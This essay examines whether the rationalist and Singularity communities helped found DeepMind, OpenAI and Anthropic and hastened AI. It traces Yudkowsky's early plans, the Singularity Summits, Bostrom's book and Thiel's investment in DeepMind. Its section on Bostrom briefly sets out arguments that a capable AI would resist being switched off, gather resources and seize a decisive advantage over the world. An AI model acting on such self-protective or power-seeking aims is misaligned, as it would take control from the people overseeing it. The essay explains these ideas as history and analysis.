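# Did the Rationalist Community Speed Up Frontier AI Development?

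## What the question asks, and who is meant

The rationalist community is a network of writers, researchers and donors that formed from about 2006 around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, and LessWrong, the discussion site he launched in 2009. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that an AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity, and much of the community came to share this worry. Critics of the rationalists, and some rationalists, think the community helped found the companies that now build the most capable AI, and that this AI arrived sooner as a result.

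The question concerns three frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models of their day. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues started DeepMind in London in 2010. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers started OpenAI in late 2015, and a group of about 15 engineers and scientists, led by people who had left OpenAI, started Anthropic in 2021. Fear of AI played some part in each founding. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor. Musk wanted a rival to Google, whose chief executive he thought far too relaxed about the danger. Anthropic's founders planned to build AI under much tighter controls than they had seen at OpenAI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article based on conversations with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, tells these stories and describes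 a "brain-stretching paradox" in which the people who profess the most worry about AI are among the most determined to build it.

Oliver Habryka, who belongs to the community and runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, made a blunter statement. In early 2023 Lightcone closed a Berkeley office that some 500 to 600 people working on AI risk and related causes had passed through. Habryka explained the decision to colleagues in messages that appear in Habryka and Pace (2023), *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. He wrote that alignment ideas, the effective altruism community and the rationality community had played "a pretty substantial role in the founding of the three leading AGI labs". Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do.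 He added that "we" seemed to have had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning when such AI arrives.

### The Singularity movement, the rationalists and the effective altruists

Habryka's "we" covers several groups with different histories. The oldest and loosest is the Singularity movement, a circle of futurists and researchers who expected machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence and mostly looked forward to it. They included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The movement's central idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in a 1993 article on the coming "technological singularity", and Kurzweil's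 *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) presented it very optimistically.

Yudkowsky started out among these people. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, the institute's stated purpose on US tax forms until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its mission later shifted to reducing the risk from AI that is not friendly, and in 2013 it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its early years, the institute told people both that superhuman AI was dangerous and that a small group might build it.

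The rationalists proper date from November 2006, when the economist Robin Hanson started a blog called Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's posts there became the seed material for LessWrong. Most of them were about how to reason, and covered probability theory, common errors of judgement and how to change one's mind on evidence. Yudkowsky cared most about applying this to AI, and readers who came for the lessons on reasoning also met the argument about AI. The community settled mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area.

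Effective altruism (EA) grew out of a separate concern with poverty. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a person who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should make comparable sacrifices for strangers abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good a donation does. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income. Some effective altruists then extended the reasoning to future generations and concluded that preventing human extinction might do the most good, which led them to AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and now called Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus area in 2016.

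*Effective Altruism*, an AFP explainer published in The Standard, describes rationalism as a "neighboring movement" that overlaps heavily with effective altruism in membership and ideas. *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, describes a division of labour in which rationalists write the diagnosis and effective altruists fund it and find the staff. Some people fit every category. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a key funder of the early AI-safety organisations, an early investor in DeepMind and, as Salon (2024) noted, one of the largest backers of both rationalism and EA.

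Insiders nevertheless distinguish rationalists from EAs. Habryka complained in October 2022 that aggressive EA recruitment had displaced much of the Bay Area rationality community, which he thought was better equipped to think sanely about alignment. The economist and blogger Noah Smith draws a sharper distinction in Noahpinion's *Four eras of San Francisco tech culture*. He traces the rationalists back to the Extropians, a group of 1990s futurists, and describes EA as a largely separate philosophy that joined the AI discussion after others had worked out its basic ideas.

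The dates support Smith on one important point. EA had barely taken shape when DeepMind was founded in 2010, so it can hardly have produced the company, whose early connections were to Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute and its donors. Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, when the lab already existed. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had much closer ties to effective altruists. The claim that "effective altruists created the AI labs" is therefore mostly wrong for DeepMind and at least arguable for Anthropic.

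Writers still treat the groups as one. The New York Times history describes Yudkowsky as a leader among people who called themselves "Rationalists or, in later years, effective altruists", as though one group had changed its name. Josh Marshall's site, Talking Points Memo, coined the label "REL nexus" in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* for rationalists, effective altruists and "long-termists", who give great weight to the far future. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, calls the rationalist community the "EA formation". These shortcuts do little harm in a description of the present scene, but they do more when the subject is who caused what, because they let evidence about a grant in 2017 count as evidence about a conversation in 2010.

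The confusion has become more important politically. In September 2026 a memo by a political adviser to Donald Trump circulated in the White House, claiming that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, helped build the EA network. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports both the memo and the denials. Amodei says he is not a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said of EA, "I don't identify with that terminology." Her husband is Karnofsky of GiveWell, who once shared a home with Dario and now works at Anthropic. The denials can be accurate despite these ties, because nobody keeps a membership roll. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a participant at an EA conference in October 2026 said the movement rests on values, not identity.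 A grant, a job, an introduction or a published paper is firmer evidence of influence than whether someone accepts the label.

### Causing a lab, hastening AI, making things worse

Habryka makes three claims in his passage, and people arguing about the rationalists often move from one to another without noticing. The founding claim is that the community caused a particular lab to exist. The timing claim is that it brought AI capabilities (what AI systems can do, whatever their aims) forward in time. The harm claim is that it made the outcome worse. Habryka was firmest about the founding claim. On harm, he said he would feel better about a world without the three labs and was "quite uncertain".

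Suppose an essay on the dangers of AI persuades a rich engineer to start a lab in 2015 that she would not otherwise have started, and in 2022 the lab releases a model that writes working software. Suppose also that an established company has read the same papers, bought the same chips and hired from the same graduate programmes, and would have released an equally good model in 2022 without her lab. The founding claim is then true, because the essay led to the lab, but the timing claim is false, because an equally good model would have come out that year anyway. The timing claim can also be true when the community had no part in founding a company, for example if a researcher who worries about AI publishes a training method and the company uses it to finish a product two years early.

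The claim that the community did harm by speeding up AI also assumes that having less time before advanced AI is worse. Habryka wrote that humanity's chances of survival "go up a good amount with more time", because alignment research needs the years. The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees. In *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, on Marginal Revolution, he quoted Habryka's passage and called the influence of these movements "truly remarkable", but said he would give the facts a "different valence". He argued that nobody takes a real interest in AI safety until AI makes progress, so on his view speed is partly what makes people cautious. His agreement about the influence adds little evidence that it happened, since he was relying on Habryka's account. But his position shows that someone can fully accept the founding and timing claims and still reject the usual conclusion that the speedup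 was harmful.

Landau-Taylor (2025) makes a different jump, from inspiring AI labs to speeding up AI. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, he argues that people who fear AI have "only accelerated" it. He writes in the opening paragraphs that they spread the belief that superintelligent AI is achievable and supremely powerful, and so inspired OpenAI and other leading labs. This influence is plausible, but it shows at most that the labs owe their existence to the warnings. The warnings sped up AI only if other people would have taken longer to do the same work.

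### Counterfactual, speed-up and replaceability

A counterfactual is what would have happened if the community had not existed or had not acted. It has to specify which parts of history are removed and which are kept. If LessWrong had never existed, Good's 1965 paper and Kurzweil's books would still have been published. An engineer who took his ambition from Kurzweil would still have had it, so his lab counts as an effect of the Singularity movement and not of the rationalists. Removing a single party introduction between a founder and an investor is an even smaller change, because the founder might have reached the same investor some other way.

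If a capability arrived in year *T* and would have arrived in year *T′* without the community, the speed-up is *T′ − T* years. In the example above it is zero. It would be two years if the established company had needed until 2024. It would be minus one if the new lab had hired away researchers who would have helped the company finish in 2021, and the essay would then have slowed AI down. The figure also depends on the capability, since a community might bring a popular chatbot forward by two years without changing the date of AGI. Habryka's phrase "quite large" could mean six months or a decade, and those would call for very different judgements.

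Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing at about the same time. The software-writing lab was fully replaceable, so founding it produced no speed-up. In real cases replaceability is partial, and nobody can observe it. Investment records and emails can show who met whom and who paid, but not what Google would have done without OpenAI.

The community's defenders can make a mistake here, as its accusers can. Showing that every separate contribution was replaceable does not show that the community was, unless the replacements would have come from outside it. Suppose two donors belong to the same network, and either would have funded a lab alone. The lab would still open if one of them were removed, so neither made a difference individually, but it would never open if the whole network were removed.

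### Five routes of influence

The community could have affected the labs by five routes, which call for different kinds of evidence.

- *Ambition.* Before anyone starts a company to build AGI, someone has to believe that AGI is possible and worth attempting. Habryka suspected that a main effect of talk about alignment was to get more people excited about AGI and keen to race towards it.
- *Introductions and capital.* Here the evidence is at its most concrete, because meetings and investments leave records. The open question is whether the money would have come from somebody else.
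- *Motive.* A person can think AGI possible and feel no need to build it. Fear that someone careless will get there first supplies the need. DeepMind's founders, by the New York Times account, believed that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world.
- *People.* Labs hire staff whom the community drew into AI in the first place. Habryka wrote that people worried about AGI had produced a "very substantial fraction" of progress towards it. He allowed that the worry might merely go along with intelligence and a taste for strange ideas, in which case the same people might have been as productive without it, though he thought this less likely.
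- *Research.* Work intended to make AI safer can also make it more useful. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate as better. Habryka's guess, and he called it a guess, was that RLHF research eased a bottleneck in turning AI into products, and so drew far more investment into the field. A firm with no ties to the rationalists could profit from the method as easily as Anthropic could.

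## How artificial general intelligence became something people set out to build

The ambition to build a machine with the full range of human intelligence is as old as the field of AI. In *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks traces the field's name to a proposal that John McCarthy and colleagues wrote in August 1955 for a workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Herbert Simon went further in a 1957 speech, which *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) reprints in part, and predicted that in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight",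 according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*.

These predictions failed, and governments that had paid for the research cut their funding in the 1970s and again around 1990. Researchers turned to problems they could solve one at a time. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss argues that this shift did lasting damage because the intelligence came from the programmers instead of the machine. For example, programmers work out how a computer can play chess, and the system they build can do nothing else.

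By 2000 most of the field worked this way, and anyone who announced a plan to build a generally intelligent machine risked sounding like a crank. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that when he needed a title for a book on the subject in about 2002, he gave up "Real AI" because he knew it was too controversial. As late as August 2010, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind hesitated before saying "AGI" when he told a San Francisco audience that he would talk about approaches to building it. According to a profile on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, he seemed to realise only then that he was stating his ambition aloud.

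Industry leaders now talk openly about AGI. In 2025 investors put money into OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that the explicit objective was to fund AGI research. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test.

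### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good gave the later movement its central argument. He had broken codes under Alan Turing during the Second World War, and for decades he returned to the idea of a machine that could do its own programming. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter sharply critical of Singularity thinking, quotes his 1962 forecast that the machine would probably arrive by 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, which he thought "cheap at the price".

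I. J. Good's 1965 paper is mostly remembered for its warning that an ultraintelligent machine must be docile. But Good wrote in the same paper that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", so the movement's founding text urged people to build one soon. His argument also changed what success in AI would be worth, because the machine would take over the work of inventing, while an ordinary invention only gives its maker a market. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to build the machine and to worry about who else might build it.

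Vernor Vinge called this idea the "singularity". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word in his 1958 obituary of John von Neumann, where he recalled von Neumann speaking of technology approaching "some essential singularity". Vinge presented the idea to science fiction readers in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), and said in an afterword that he meant it seriously. In a 1993 article, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and expected a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

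Ray Kurzweil's forecast was much more optimistic and reached a much larger public. Under his "law of accelerating returns," each generation of technology helps people build the next, so progress is exponential. From this he predicted that by 2029 an AI would do everything a human can do, and that by 2045 people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. His main evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, that arrive at ever shorter intervals. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that the chart really plots a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale. This is a good objection, because people remember recent events in more detail, so almost any list of milestones will crowd together near its end. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own forecasts 86 percent accurate, but some independent estimates were much lower.

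Kurzweil's forecasts could be influential without being sound, and Bill Gates had praised him as a predictor of AI. In December 2012 Google hired him as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language. The most famous forecaster of machine intelligence now worked for one of the few companies rich enough to pursue it, which made the subject a good deal more respectable. His hiring is weaker evidence that he changed Google's plans. Google had started its neural-network project, Google Brain, the year before, and Google's co-founder Larry Page recruited Kurzweil because Page already liked his ideas.

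Little of this influence came from the rationalists. In 2008 an interviewer assumed that Eliezer Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple, and the conversation went badly, as the interviewer admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. By then Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagreed about the most important point, whether a superhuman machine would be good for people by default.

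### The Singularity Institute's plan

They had been closer in 2000. Yudkowsky was then a regular on the mailing list of the Extropians, futurists who hoped technology would lift the limits on human life, including death. Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote to the same list. Members shared Good's and Vinge's ideas there, and those who took the ideas seriously found one another years before any of them had an institution.

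Yudkowsky (2000) announced "The Plan to Singularity" in *SITE*, a message to the list dated 1 January. He proposed using open-source software to "spark the creation of an AI industry", with a target date of 2010 if work started soon. In an overview near the start of *The Plan to Singularity*, he promised to explain "why 2005 would be better". At this stage Yudkowsky thought sooner was better and meant to cause the speed-up himself.

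He co-founded the Singularity Institute that July with the same intention. In a 2001 announcement, preserved as the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity". The institute planned to build a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite itself, improving repeatedly until it became the first AI beyond human level. It was also starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". "Friendly" meant benevolent toward people, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out design features that he thought would make an AI benevolent.

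The institute's engineering work in these years came to almost nothing. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute launched Flare, a programming language for AI development, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. No frontier lab uses anything that descends from the seed AI designs. If the institute sped up AI during this period, it did so by persuading other people to want to build it.

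Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky stopped believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is morally right and act on it, a belief that had made building one quickly look safe. He came to see that a machine could be extremely intelligent and care nothing for human morality. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and eventually deciding that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to do this.

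Building the machine remained the institute's official mission until 2006, and the idea survived the change of mission. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in 2012, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell restated the institute's argument before criticising it for skipping steps. As he understood it, whoever worked out the theory of friendliness could build the AI directly or give the theory to others who were building one. Readers who came to the institute for its warning therefore also encountered the idea that a small group with the right theory might determine humanity's future.

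Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind two years later, disagreed with Yudkowsky in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. Legg wrote that solving friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, and that anyone who insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win. He also doubted that it could be solved without a concrete AGI design to study. Yudkowsky replied that people who wanted AGI were pressing ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had worked out, on the excuse that someone else would otherwise build it first. Legg said this did not change his point. "You're just one small group out of many around the world doing AI research," he told Yudkowsky. Legg's wish to build AGI did not come from this exchange, since he had wanted to build it for years and Yudkowsky was trying to persuade him to delay.

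### The name

Legg had also supplied the name. When Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were stuck for a title, Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives. Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed wrong for a chess champion like IBM's Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used that term for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The new phrase had the advantage of recalling "general intelligence", the psychologists' term for what IQ tests are supposed to measure. Voss remembers the naming slightly differently and credits Goertzel, Legg and himself together.

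Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" earlier, in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes his definition, which covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations. Goertzel learned of the article some years after choosing his title. That two people arrived at the phrase independently suggests the idea was already circulating, though only Goertzel's use of it caught on.

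Goertzel worked hard to promote the term "artificial general intelligence." Springer published the book *Artificial General Intelligence* with the date 2007 (Goertzel's post gives 2005), and in 2008 he and others began an annual AGI conference. The term gave an old goal a name that was not associated with failed predictions. A young researcher could say "I work on AGI" and mean what McCarthy had meant by AI, without having to explain why the rest of the field was doing something else.

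The meaning of AGI changed as companies adopted the term. For Goertzel, an AGI is a system of general scope that generalises well across goals and contexts. OpenAI's mission statement defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* records that the research institute AI Now had by then dismissed the term as "purely a marketing term". That criticism is fair to the later usage but not to the original, because Goertzel chose the term for an academic book when there was nothing to sell.

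### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That winter Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and investor, offered to match donations to it up to $100,000, and he became its most important backer. In 2006 Thiel, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University, and the institute ran it every year until 2012.

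The organisers deliberately chose speakers with different views. At the first Summit, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky spoke alongside the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who was openly sceptical of them. In 2007 the institute brought in Brooks, then at MIT, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Some speakers thought AGI was centuries away and others expected it in their lifetimes, so a professor or an investor could attend without seeming to have joined a movement.

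The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) claims about 1,000 Summit attendees a year and coverage in *Time*, *Wired* and The New York Times, and presents the organisation as "a networking center for scientists, entrepreneurs, and investors". The plan was an appeal to donors, and most attendees had presumably bought tickets because the subject already interested them, so the attendance figures are weak evidence of how many minds the Summits changed. The networking claim has better support. Hassabis hesitated over "AGI" at the 2010 Summit, and he and Legg met Thiel through the Summit.

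In 2012 the institute sold the event to Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, and soon dropped "Singularity" from its own name. It wanted mathematicians to take its research seriously, and by then its association with futurists was hindering that more than helping.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a book by Nick Bostrom that Oxford University Press published in 2014, gave the institute's argument more standing than any conference did. Bostrom had left the Extropian list for Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005.

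Bostrom first argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so an extremely capable system can pursue almost any aim, however foolish. He then argues that almost any aim gives a capable system reason to protect itself and gather resources, because it will achieve less if someone switches it off or it runs short of materials. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had made a similar case in 2008. Bostrom's example, from a 2003 paper, is a machine told to make paperclips that converts everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. He adds that AI might progress very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. The leading project could then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world before any rival caught up.

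Few of the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) were new to readers of Yudkowsky, who had published a chapter on AI risk in a 2008 volume that Bostrom co-edited. Bostrom made them respectable by writing as an Oxford philosopher, without Kurzweil's confidence about dates, and by reporting surveys in which the median AI expert gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by about 2040. The book reached busy people who would never have read a mailing list. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both recommended it in public before they founded OpenAI in 2015.

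Bostrom wanted his readers to be cautious and to cooperate. But a wealthy reader could accept his whole argument and conclude that someone careful should run the first project, and that it should therefore be his own. The arguments for caution and for starting a lab share nearly all their premises, but they differ on whether anyone can stop the other builders. In the book, Bostrom hopes this is possible but says little about how it could be done.

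It cannot have had this effect on DeepMind, since Google had bought that company in January 2014, months before publication.

### Other sources of the same ambition

Any credit or blame given to the Singularity movement has to account for the many other people who wanted to build artificial general intelligence. Turing, McCarthy and Minsky had that goal first, and the movement partly grew out of their influence. Good had worked for Turing, and Minsky had mentored Kurzweil at MIT. Minsky never accepted the field's turn to narrow problems and was still complaining about it in the 2000s. A student in 2005 could have picked up the original goal from Minsky's books alone.

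Science fiction had spread the idea of artificial general intelligence to the wider public. TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) recounts a 1964 BBC interview in which Clarke said computers would "completely out-think their makers". Four years later he and Stanley Kubrick created HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with Minsky as an adviser. Science fiction surely shaped many founders' imaginations, but it doesn't explain well why people set out to build such a system, because the researchers who avoided the subject in 2000 had seen the same films.

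The academic line is a more serious rival. Jürgen Schmidhuber began working on self-improving programs in Munich in the late 1980s. He later moved to IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, where his colleague Marcus Hutter developed a mathematical theory of the ideal general agent. Hutter's agent, AIXI, considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it makes the goal exact. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, and in 2007 the two men published a measure of how intelligent any agent is:

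Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. An agent therefore scores well only if it succeeds across many environments, and the simple ones count most. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel calls Hutter and his students the best example of theory leading to practical AGI systems. This work did not depend on Yudkowsky, Vinge or the fear of extinction.

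But the academics are hard to separate from the movement. The 2007 *Artificial General Intelligence* volume contains chapters by Schmidhuber, Hutter and Voss alongside one by Yudkowsky, who had circulated a draft on his own mailing list in 2002. Voss says that by 2001 several researchers had "independently concluded" it was time to go back to the original goal, but within a few years some of them were reading and publishing alongside the futurists. Legg had worked for Goertzel, a leading figure in the Singularity movement, before he studied with Hutter, and nobody can now isolate a single source for his ambition.

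Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the rationalist movement influenced a lab. DeepMind and OpenAI use Goertzel's term "artificial general intelligence", but McCarthy and others had long spoken of "human-level AI", and a lab could have pursued the same goal under that name. A distinctive combination of beliefs is better evidence. Minsky and Schmidhuber wanted to build general intelligence and were not much afraid of it, while film audiences feared it but were not trying to build it. The belief that such a machine could destroy humanity, and that the right response is to organise a careful group to build it first, matches the Singularity Institute's 2001 programme almost word for word. A founder who gives that reason probably got it from the movement, either directly or through someone else.

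In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. After that, large companies had commercial reasons to spend heavily on AI, regardless of what anyone had written about the Singularity. Investors had no such reasons in 2010, when DeepMind's founders were looking for money. The movement's support is hardest to replace in those early years, when almost nobody else with money would have listened to a pitch for AGI. The goal later became common. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries, far more than any Bay Area network could have staffed or paid for. But DeepMind and OpenAI had been advertising the goal for years by then, so the count doesn't show how many of those projects would have declared it if nobody had gone first.

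## DeepMind: how its founders met their first investor

Shane Legg already had ties to the Singularity movement when he and Demis Hassabis went looking for money in 2010. A New Zealander trained in mathematics, Legg wrote software, mostly for American AI companies, until he returned to university in 2003. In June 2008 he defended his doctoral thesis in Lugano before a committee that included Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, according to a notice from the Università della Svizzera italiana, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). The thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), argues that no general-purpose program could outperform agents like Hutter's AIXI.

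When Legg finished his thesis, he won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize. He did not need the prize money to stay in research, because the Swiss National Science Foundation also gave him a research grant, according to The Lecture List's *Machine super intelligence*, an advertisement for one of his talks. The prize came too late to influence the thesis, but it shows that people around the institute thought highly of his work two years before he needed an investor.

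By 2009 Legg was a researcher at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where he got to know Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had recently completed a doctorate in neuroscience. On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk at Birkbeck College for the UK Transhumanist Association, whose members hoped to extend human abilities through technology. *ExtroBritannia* (estropico, 2009) advertised the talk on the Extropians' mailing list. Legg began with definitions of intelligence and ended by asking whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, counted 50 people in the audience and thought the last slide, a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, deserved the most attention.

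In a podcast interview, Ferriss's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby said that a 2009 lecture by Legg, probably this one, "caused the foundation of DeepMind". Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a history of DeepMind that draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. According to Mallaby, Legg argued that better algorithms, more data and faster computers were leading to an intelligence explosion that people might not be able to control. Mallaby said that when a listener asked how to stop it, Legg giggled and repeated the question.

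By Mallaby's own account, Hassabis had wanted to build AI since he was about 17, and Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had convinced him that it was possible, so "caused" is too strong. As a partner, Legg could offer him a theory of general intelligence and acquaintances who took the goal seriously.

### The Singularity Summit and Peter Thiel

Both men spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. Legg described an "Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient", a practical version of the intelligence measure he had published with Hutter. The quotient is calculated by running a program in a large sample of simple computer-generated environments and averaging the rewards it earns. Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post from that month, rated this the most interesting talk at the event.

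The Summit also gave them access to its co-founder Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's main donor. Metz and colleagues report that Eliezer Yudkowsky made the introduction, and that Hassabis approached Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Millicosm's *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's history, says that Legg first introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. At his book launch, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby left Yudkowsky out of the story and said simply that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference. These versions are compatible if the party was part of the Summit weekend, and none contradicts Yudkowsky's role.

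Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight, which players count as equal in value although they move differently. Thiel was interested enough to invite him back the next day, when Hassabis pitched DeepMind with Legg and their third co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman.

Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, agreed to invest a little over $2 million for about half of DeepMind. Metz and colleagues give the sum as £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. The Breakdown's *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter article that retells parts of Mallaby's book, gives it as $2.3 million in December 2010 for nearly half the company. In conversation, Mallaby rounds this to $2 million at a valuation of $4 million.

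Thiel's introduction would have achieved little without Luke Nosek, one of his partners at Founders Fund. Nosek had worked with Thiel at PayPal and had pushed the fund to invest heavily in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. In 2010 he was looking for another founder like Musk. Other partners balked when Hassabis insisted on staying in London, but Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings. Mallaby told Ferriss that Nosek was the enthusiast who got the fund "across the line", while Thiel was interested but kept his distance.

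The fund's unusual way of making decisions helped. Most venture firms vote on investments, so a few doubtful partners can block a deal. Thiel thought voting produced portfolios of middling companies that nobody objected to, so he encouraged partners to follow their own convictions. He also liked what he saw in Hassabis. He told Mallaby that founders with a mission tend to have one company inside them, and that Hassabis's was a company to build AGI. Neither reason depends on agreeing with Yudkowsky about the danger of AI.

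### Was there any other money?

Mallaby thinks DeepMind's founders had no alternative to their first investor. "There was no plan B," he said at the Council on Foreign Relations, because nobody else was crazy enough to fund an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. Hassabis had some experience of British investors. In the late 1990s, while he was raising money for his video game company, Elixir, a London venture capitalist gave him far too much to drink at lunch and offered him a job as a currency trader.

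But Hassabis did find another backer in 2010, David Gammon, an angel investor (someone who puts his own money into very young companies). Gammon was ready to invest on condition that the founders also pitch to his wife and three teenage sons. The family voted unanimously in favour. "I couldn't have got this off the ground without David Gammon," Hassabis later told Mallaby, according to The Breakdown. Gammon thought that AGI had a deeply religious aspect and described the work as finding "God's algorithm". These accounts do not connect him with Yudkowsky or the Summit. They also do not give the amount he invested, and Mallaby's book treats him as an eccentric exception, so it is doubtful that he could have paid for a laboratory on his own.

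Hassabis would probably have reached Thiel even without Yudkowsky's introduction, because he had been preparing for a year and he and Legg were both speaking at the Summit, which Thiel had helped to start. Without the Summit, his chances would have been much worse, because he lived in London and, according to Business Insider, DeepMind was one of Thiel's first investments outside Silicon Valley's orbit. If the Singularity Institute had never existed, Thiel would not have spent years among people who discussed AGI as a real possibility. He might then have dismissed the pitch, as most investors did, or he might have backed it simply because it was unfashionable.

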